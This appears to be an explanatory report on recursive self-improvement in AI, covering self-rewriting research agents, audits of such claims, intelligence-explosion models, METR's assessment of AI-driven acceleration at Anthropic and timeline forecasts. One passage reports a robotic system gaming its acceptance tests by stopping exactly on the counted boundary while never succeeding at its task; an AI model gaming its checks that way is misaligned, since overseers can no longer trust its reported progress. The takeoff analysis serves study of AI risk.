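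After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the rewriting and powered the agents in the SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them in the Polyglot tests. The harness from the SWE-bench run also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%.

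The path to the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored below their parents. A search that keeps only improvements, as AIDE² does, would have discarded them. Keeping an archive helps answer the objection that automated search will miss ideas that start out worse than existing methods, because the search can return to those ideas later. However, these two versions were only small changes within one harness, and neither was a new approach to AI.

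Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the rewrites. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the newer agents were better at rewriting. But the agents being rewritten soon differed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill at rewriting. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that codes better will improve itself better. Chen and colleagues cite later work in which an agent's score poorly predicted how well its descendants performed.

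### Rehearsing a search on old results

Testing a search strategy usually means running a whole search with it, so improving a strategy can take many searches. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of new searches needed by reusing old ones. The system saves every attempt from a finished search, with its score, in a tree. An agent then writes new strategies, and a program replays them on the saved trees. When a strategy selects a branch to continue, the program looks up the recorded result instead of running the experiment again. The system uses the strategy with the best replay score for the next real search, then adds the tree from that search to the collection.

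One task was to write a fast program for the lasso, a common statistical method. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dream-RSI used 317 calls to the agent that writes the candidate programs, compared with 550 for a fixed strategy. Its program took 2,931 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,587 for the fixed strategy's program. The lower average came from one large dataset, and the program was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, Dream-RSI used 1,879 calls instead of 3,200, and its program was faster on five of the six datasets.

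Zheng and colleagues also report using 162 times fewer calls than an earlier system, but that system ran on a different and probably much weaker model. In another test, Dream-RSI improved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 72.5% to 80.9%. The researchers didn't run a fixed strategy for comparison, because it would have cost more than $100,000.

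Replays could shorten the time between rounds of improvement, but they can only return results that an earlier search recorded. An agent can learn from them to abandon bad branches sooner, but it still has to run real experiments to find out how an untried idea performs.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist covers more of the research process than any of these systems. It comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop, a smaller meeting that usually has lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

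This is evidence that a machine can carry a modest research project from start to finish, but not that it can improve itself, since the papers do not change the system that wrote them. Passing review is a less reliable test than a measured result. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage narrowed once people carried out the ideas. On FML-Bench, both versions of the AI Scientist scored below Weco's human-built agent, though the differences among the leading agents were small.

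### Three depths of self-improvement

How much a system can gain by changing itself depends on which part it changes:

- **Harness.** The system changes its prompts, memory, tools or search strategy. A change takes effect immediately, but the language model limits what it can achieve.
- **Training method.** The system changes how it trains its own model, for example by choosing the data or the training recipe. The model's abilities can then change too, but each round needs a training run.
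- **Architecture and learning rule.** The system changes the structure of its model and the procedure by which the model learns. This is the depth that the takeoff argument is mainly about, and for a large model each round could take months.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between harness changes, which are faster and easier to undo, and model changes, which are slower but last longer.

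| System | What it changes | Depth | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Another agent's code | Harness | Model weights, outer agent, acceptance rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Harness | Model weights, rules for the archive |
| Dream-RSI | Its search strategy | Harness | Model weights, the agent that writes strategies |
| AI Scientist | Nothing in itself | None | The whole system |
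| MetaRSI-v1 | Its harness, training data and some weights | Training method, in part | Architecture, training algorithm, outermost agent |

MetaRSI-v1 has the deepest demonstrated self-improvement loop of these systems. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways it can improve an open model with 35 billion weights: turning its own experience into training data, editing its harness, or training a small set of weights added to the model. One agent decides which change to make next and rewrites the instructions for proposing changes. A second agent revises the first agent's policy after each round, but nothing revises the second agent.

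The first round, which combined editing the harness with training the weights, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Editing only the harness raised it by 6.6 points, and training only the weights raised it by 3.9. But people had defined the range of possible training recipes, and the system did not invent a training algorithm or change the architecture.

Its later gains also shrank, falling to 1.4 points by the fifth round, possibly because high scores leave less room for improvement. Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds of harness changes on six leading models, whose average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.0 to 91.3. The gains were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, or 37%, 22% and 12% of the errors remaining before each round. The gains therefore shrank even relative to the room for improvement, although the last errors may also be the hardest to fix.

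Tan and colleagues expect such fading. They describe the system as an amplifier that makes better use of the model's existing abilities but can't create knowledge the model lacks. New information has to come from outside sources, such as documents, experiments or people. If this is right, such a loop could speed up research only as fast as it can gather new information.

No research agent in the table has closed a loop at the third depth. DiscoRL found a new learning rule and the team of agents behind CFDN found a new architecture, but neither discovery was used to run the next search. The CFDN agents used GPT-6 Astra throughout, and nobody rebuilt them on the architecture they had found. Much narrower systems, which improve how a network learns but do not do research, have come closer. Zhang and colleagues mention a learned optimiser from 2021 that helped to train itself, and Ren and colleagues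 trace neural networks that modify their own weights back to 1993.

A loop's depth is also separate from whether it is recursive. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" in its full sense only for systems that also improve whatever rewrites the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine largely meets this condition, although it changes only a harness. The main run of AIDE² does not meet it. The takeoff argument requires both depth and recursion, and so far the systems with the fastest rounds have worked at the shallowest depth.

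### Testing the product instead of the recursion

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), critics object that most of these systems hard-code the procedure for self-improvement and vary only what it works on. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers usually test whether the final product is better, which can't show whether the process that made it has become better at making improvements. This criticism also applies to systems whose procedure does change.

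They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving:

- 54 tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it.
- 20 checked the results of at least two complete runs.
- 26 claimed that the improver itself had become better. Of these, 23 made some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget.

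Chen and colleagues use an example to show why the starting system matters. Suppose any improver would raise system A by 0.1 and system B by 0.8, even though both score zero now. If researchers see an old improver work on A and a new one on B, the new one will look far better, although the two are equally good. A better improver may also appear worse if it works on a system already near its limit.

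Of the four studies with a proper comparison, MetaRSI-v1 and two others found that the later improver was better. In the fourth, STOP, the improved version helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This suggests that a recursive loop may work only with a strong enough model, which is one way a threshold could appear.

Even progress on a system's own tests can be misleading. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, changes kept passing the acceptance tests over 123 rounds, yet the robot never succeeded at its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the object. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the system accepted, so the loop was much less autonomous than a reader might assume from the number of rounds.

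An AI assistant did most of the audit's initial coding, and human checks of a random sample found many errors. In that sample, only 45% of the studies that call their systems recursively self-improving had tested on fresh tasks and 14% had checked repeated runs, so the full count probably makes the field look better than it is. The audit also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and doesn't measure how much AI has accelerated research inside companies. Chen and colleagues conclude that few studies have tested the claim that matters most for a takeoff, not that the loops fail.

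### An experiment that would show compounding

Chen and colleagues say that to show compounding, researchers would have to compare improvers with their predecessors from the same starting point over several rounds and find that the advantage grows. A single improver that beats its predecessor is not enough to show this.

A team could do this by saving the improver after every round, with each one produced by the one before. It would then give all the improvers identical copies of the same starting system, the same budget and no human help, run each several times, and score the results on new tasks. Suppose the average gains, in points, come out in one of these ways:

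| Improver | Compounding | Steady | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After round 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After round 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| After round 3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The improver gets better in all three columns, but each new version adds more than the last only in the first column. The team could not distinguish the three cases by comparing only the original with the version after round 1. They should also repeat the test with other starting systems, because the later improvers may be good only at improving systems like their own.

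Takeoff speed also depends on how long each round takes, so the team would have to record the time and cost of every round, including failed attempts.

MetaRSI-v1 has come closest to this experiment. It includes one comparison in which both improvers started from the same system, and the later improver won by 2.3 points. By the fifth round, the version with the updated improver was gaining only 0.7 points more per round than the version without it. That looks like the pattern in the fading column, but by then the two versions were working on different systems, so the later rounds aren't a proper test.

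The main obstacle is chance variation between runs. If repeated runs of the same improver typically differ from their average by 2 points, a team needs about 63 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Testing four improvers on one starting system would therefore take about 250 runs. At AIDE²'s pace, a 50-step run takes about four days, so the experiment would need around 1,000 days of running time, although many runs could take place at once. Srikanth and colleagues stopped at three runs per agent because more would have been too expensive.

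## How taking human researchers out changes the pace

AIDE² rewrote a research agent about once every two hours for eight days, and no person had to act between attempts. How much time this saves depends on what share of the time people took up before.

A research cycle has four steps. Someone has an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and judges the result. Let *h* be the share of the cycle's time that people take up. If machines did all of that work instantly, only a share of 1 − *h* would remain, so the cycle could run at most

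1/(1 − *h*)

times as fast. That is twice as fast if *h* is 0.5 and ten times as fast if *h* is 0.9. Real machines also need some time. If they do people's share of the work *s* times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *h* + *h*/*s*), so with *h* at 0.9, machines that work ten times as fast as people speed up the cycle only 5.3 times.

Much of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, 90 of them human work. Automating half of the human work makes the cycle 1.8 times as fast, and automating 80 of the 90 hours makes it five times as fast. Automating the last ten hours then doubles that speed. A lab could therefore see modest speed-ups for years and a large one at the end, and a lab that keeps a ten-hour human review in every cycle gives up half the possible speed.

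Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies similar reasoning to programming. If half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and every piece of code still needs as much of that work as before, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code the team produces. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One person replied with an example from product development, where a team can test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

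The limit applies to the time each cycle takes, but progress also depends on how much each cycle achieves. Machines could need fewer cycles if they choose better experiments than human researchers do, or waste the time they save if they choose worse ones.

People take up almost none of the time in a running architecture search, so its *h* is already close to zero. Zoph and Le's controller went through 12,800 candidates without waiting for human input, which is why Shah thought that automation could not explain a sudden jump in architecture search. People still choose the search space, set the goal and decide which experiments should follow. Suppose this takes them six weeks and the search itself takes two. Then *h* is 0.75, and removing people makes the cycle at most four times as fast. If a faster method cuts the search to one day, *h* rises to about 0.98 and the maximum speedup to 43 times.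 But if the result has to be tested in a three-month training run after the original two-week search, *h* falls to 0.29 and the maximum speedup to 1.4 times. Removing people therefore matters most where experiments are quick, and experiments on new architectures for large models are slow.

### When AI does the research

Premise 6 of the takeoff argument requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so one such speed-up is not enough. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether progress could accelerate in this way with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought calls such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

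Its simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months.

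Economists use a more general version of this model. Let *S* be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *E* be the research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well parallel work adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

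While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. For *S* to keep growing at a steady rate, the growth of *E*^λ has to cancel out the growth of *S*^β, so *S* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *E*. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. (Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as *E* when growth is exponential, so *r* is also the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative effort, which is Forethought's definition.)

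Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort. *E* is then proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as *S* improves if λ is larger than β, which means that *r* is above 1. It stays the same if *r* is exactly 1 and falls if *r* is lower. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, two of Forethought's cases look like this:

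| λ | β | *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |

In the first case, the doublings would all be over within 82 days, which is impossible, so *r* must fall before then. Forethought expects physical limits to lower it eventually but doesn't know how far above human level those limits lie. In the second case, progress slows from the start, but the software becomes about 32 times as good in 300 days. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of current progress in leading AI systems, including the contribution of more and better chips. So a very fast first year doesn't require *r* to be above 1, although sustained acceleration does.

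λ also affects how strongly growth accelerates. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.2, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Forethought's growth curves don't account for duplicated work, so they probably make an explosion look too steep.

The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and separates two effects of better technology, which makes AI research cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that extra work on one cannot fully make up for too little work on another. If an AI can write code but can't choose a research direction, running more copies of it therefore helps less and less, much as in the research cycle, until AI learns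 to choose directions too.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Forethought collected these estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
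| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant field, but its estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers and ignores how good they are. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7%.

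These figures need several corrections before they apply to automated AI research. Forethought raises them by up to a factor of two because better prompts and harnesses multiply the gains from better training, and by perhaps another factor of two because efficiency doesn't capture new capabilities. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because the past improvements happened while computing power was growing quickly. The final range includes both explosion and slowdown. The corrections rest mainly on judgement, and they are large enough to move the estimate across 1.

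Forethought is more confident about the initial speed-up. A company that can train a leading model today could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and probably millions within a few years. Forethought thinks this could shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to a month or two. But the first fully automated researchers may need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

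### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which require chips. Economists call how well one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments, the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research depends equally on labour and computation, and AI supplies ten times as much labour while computation stays the same. If σ is 0, research doesn't speed up at all. If σ is 0.5, it becomes 1.8 times as fast and can never become more than twice as fast, however much labour AI supplies, the same as for a research cycle with *h* at 0.5. If σ is 1, research becomes 3.2 times as fast, and more labour can keep speeding it up without limit.

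Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, labour and computation are good substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The other version accounts for the growing amount of computation that frontier experiments need, and gives a σ close to 0. For example, if a company doubles its computation while its largest models also need twice as much, it can run twice as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more at full size than before. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computation and wages, and they present their work as a first estimate.

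Forethought has several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need, so if a laptop could one day train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. AIs doing the research could catch mistakes before starting an experiment, and they could watch every run and stop it once the result was clear. They could also put more effort into prompts and harnesses, which need relatively little computation to test.

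These replies are most convincing for harnesses and least convincing for architectures. OpenAI was predicting how a single design would behave at a larger scale. Predicting which of several designs will perform best is harder, because rankings can reverse as models grow, as they did in the experiments behind CFDN. Testing each design at several small sizes can reveal some of these reversals, but it takes more runs.

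Besides computation for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computation to run AI researchers, computation to train new models, human labour and data as possible bottlenecks. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves less computation for testing their ideas. Data may be easier to replace, since *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world if good existing data ran out.

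### Training runs that take months

A new architecture or learning rule usually brings no benefit until a model has been trained with it, and Forethought notes that the main training phase of a leading model can occupy large data centres for several months.

If each generation takes three months to train, a company can train four in a row in a year. For AI to become 100 times as good in that year, each generation would have to be more than three times as good as the last. A company might manage this, but most of what it discovered during a training run would have to wait for the next one.

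Forethought replies that training runs could get shorter. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten for a better model. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes two-thirds as long as the one before, all the later runs together take six more months. But efficiency has to rise by half in every generation to shorten the runs this much, and only gains beyond that can improve the model.

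Companies would probably accept shorter training runs if progress became so fast that a model might be outdated within weeks. They could also look for improvements that need no retraining. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. The delay still matters for an argument about architectures and learning rules. If AI first speeds up by improving harnesses, as current research agents do, a new architecture may arrive in the middle of the acceleration instead of causing it.

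### Harder ideas and weak evaluation

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but the worked examples hold β constant. As software approaches the best that a given stock of chips allows, *r* must fall to zero. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that growth in any finite system will slow long before it becomes infinite, so that progress follows an S-shaped curve, but says nobody knows when AI research would reach the flatter part.

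Forethought sees no good reason for that point to lie just above human level. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. The same reasoning supports premise 3 of the takeoff argument, that far better learners are possible. It makes a high ceiling plausible but doesn't show how much work each step towards it would take.

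Weak evaluation could slow research even if good ideas remained plentiful, because an automated researcher can keep an improvement only if it can recognise one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model already solves almost every task in a benchmark, a better model can hardly score higher. There has never been a reliable way to score many parts of research, such as deciding whether a question is worth asking.

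This problem is smaller for architecture searches because they can use pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw language model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to do things like solve science problems and write code. A search for better ways to train a model on long research projects may therefore lack the clear feedback that an architecture search gets.

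### How fast algorithms have been improving

Algorithmic efficiency was improving quickly long before AI could do much of the research. The table's estimate for modern AI models comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), as reported in *From AGI to ASI*, and the others come from Forethought. The yearly gains and the doubling time for modern models are calculated from the published figures.

| What improved | Doubling time | Gain per year |
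|---|---|---|
| Training computation for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Experience needed to learn Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Training computation for language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Training computation for Go | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Training computation for modern AI models | 4.6 months | 6-fold |

The estimates for games cover shorter periods or measure something different, and even the one for language models could be from 5 to 14 months. The estimates also leave out much of what happens after the main training, where a single new technique often has the same effect as five times the training computation, at least in some areas.

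*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold each year, combining a cautious threefold gain from algorithms with a 1.5-fold gain from better hardware and a 2.5-fold gain from higher spending. Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates have typically been too high.

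Accounts differ on where these gains came from. *From AGI to ASI* attributes them largely to many small changes that add up. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Both can be right, since small changes may produce most of the gain in an ordinary year and a single architecture may produce most of it over a decade. If progress in an ordinary year comes from small changes, AI can speed it up by finding and testing them faster, without discovering another architecture as important as the transformer.

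### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

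According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

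When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the release of a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the data look more like steady acceleration.

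METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI separately found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So at least some of the faster progress seems to have come from a new way of training models.

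METR's main conclusion is that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks.

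The published figures also provide little evidence about the pace of research without people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration at Anthropic therefore came mostly from people working faster with AI. It shows that AI can greatly reduce the human share of a research cycle, but no one has measured the effect of removing that share altogether.

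Outsiders may learn about such an acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months after that date.

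### How much faster the researchers became

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) She treats overall capability as training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. The growth rates above give similar results. If training computation grows fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve 3.3 times as fast from a baseline of threefold yearly efficiency gains, or 2.8 times as fast from a baseline of sixfold gains.

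Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so speeding up algorithmic progress two- or threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. She therefore estimates that researchers are currently sped up about tenfold, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

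Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which she considers much more valuable than having ten times as many researchers. One person working ten times as fast avoids the duplicated work and waiting that often slow down ten people. In the feedback model, a low λ limits the gains from adding people, but making each person faster may largely avoid that limit.

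If Cotra's estimate is about right, making researchers ten times faster only doubled the pace of progress. This is roughly what one would expect from the limit on a research cycle, because chips and training runs did not also become ten times faster. Removing the remaining human work might therefore speed up progress much less than "full automation" suggests, unless AI also needs fewer experiments.

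Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also use computation to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments as well. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

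labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI tripled research labour and Anthropic tripled research computation, progress would be three times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.8 times as fast, and the extra computation alone 1.6 times. Allowing for growth in research computation, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, compared with more than 1.5 times if AI caused less than half.

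His estimate depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research computation. The company could settle much of this by publishing the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computation among uses.

The dispute matters for a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips is fixed in that scenario. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. METR's results greatly raised his estimate for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have added a great deal of labour.

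Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. A twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strict view that scarce computation would block almost any acceleration, but computation could still become the bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that research computation grew too, METR's result is weaker evidence even against the strict view. Davidson also became slightly more optimistic about the third stage, because methods such as reinforcement learning had made progress easier than he expected. Overall, he shifted strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion after that.

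### Whether architecture search contributed

There is no public evidence that any of the acceleration at Anthropic came from an architecture or learning rule found by automated search. Search may still have contributed, because Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things. But developers who publish how they train large models still use optimisers that people designed, and people also invented the transformer. In March 2025, Forethought noted that GPT-4 could help design architectures, but knew of no case in which this had advanced the frontier.

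Automated search has improved other parts of AI development. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an evolutionary search that found faster methods for multiplying matrices and better circuits for chips in production. These discoveries can make existing networks cheaper to train and run without changing their architecture or how they learn.

The measurements therefore support premise 6, that AI can bring the next improvement sooner, more than premise 4, that a search can find a far better learner. METR's result would be just as likely if AI had only helped people write code, fix errors and run more of the experiments they already had in mind. The historical estimates of *r* also combine every kind of software improvement, and nobody has published a separate estimate for searched architectures or learning rules.

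A company could directly measure how much automated search contributed to a recent model by replacing each component that came out of a search with the best human-designed alternative, then training both versions at several sizes. The search's contribution would be the extra computation the human-designed version needed to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues used this method on small transformers to measure improvements that people had made. With the largest models, a company would probably have to extrapolate from smaller runs, because each full-size comparison would take another training run of several months.

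## Forecasts that depend on automated AI research

A forecast of how automated research will affect AI depends on when AI takes over the research, how much that speeds up progress, and how long the faster pace lasts.

Suppose AI takes over at the start of 2030, when superintelligence is still ten years away at the old pace. The faster pace lasts two years, after which progress returns to the old pace. The result then depends heavily on the second input:

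| Speed-up | Progress in the two fast years | Progress still needed | Superintelligence arrives at the start of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 years | 6 years | 2038 |
| 3 times | 6 years | 4 years | 2036 |
| 5 times | 10 years | None | 2032 |
| 10 times | 10 years, all in the first year | None | 2031 |

Changing only the size of the speed-up moves the forecast date of superintelligence by up to seven years. Delaying automation by a year moves it by less than a year, and not at all if the speed-up is twofold or threefold, because the two fast years then bring the same progress whenever they come. How long the speed-up lasts can matter just as much as its size. If a fivefold speed-up lasts one year instead of two, the forecast moves from 2032 to 2036.

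In real forecasts, the pace of progress also affects the date of automation, because AI speeds up research long before it can replace researchers. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, placed the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

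### The AI Futures Project's latest model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Its model first estimates when a company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate this by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume that the result keeps doubling at regular intervals. If AI makes coding three times as fast today, the result is 2. After two doublings it is 8, so coding is nine times as fast. Later stages of the model cover the automation of research judgement and the acceleration that follows.

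METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from it that AI now speeds up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

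| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

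All the group's forecasters now expect this researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. So the forecast moved earlier by a year or more, mainly because of a new estimate of the present speed-up.

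Several of the methods use data from the same company, so they are less independent than they look. The earliest date is also sensitive to the 1.7 figure. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model's dates became later, because those runs had been accelerating less steeply.

These forecasts also depend a good deal on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. This was partly because a new model had impressed him, and he now thought automated coding would require AI to handle tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

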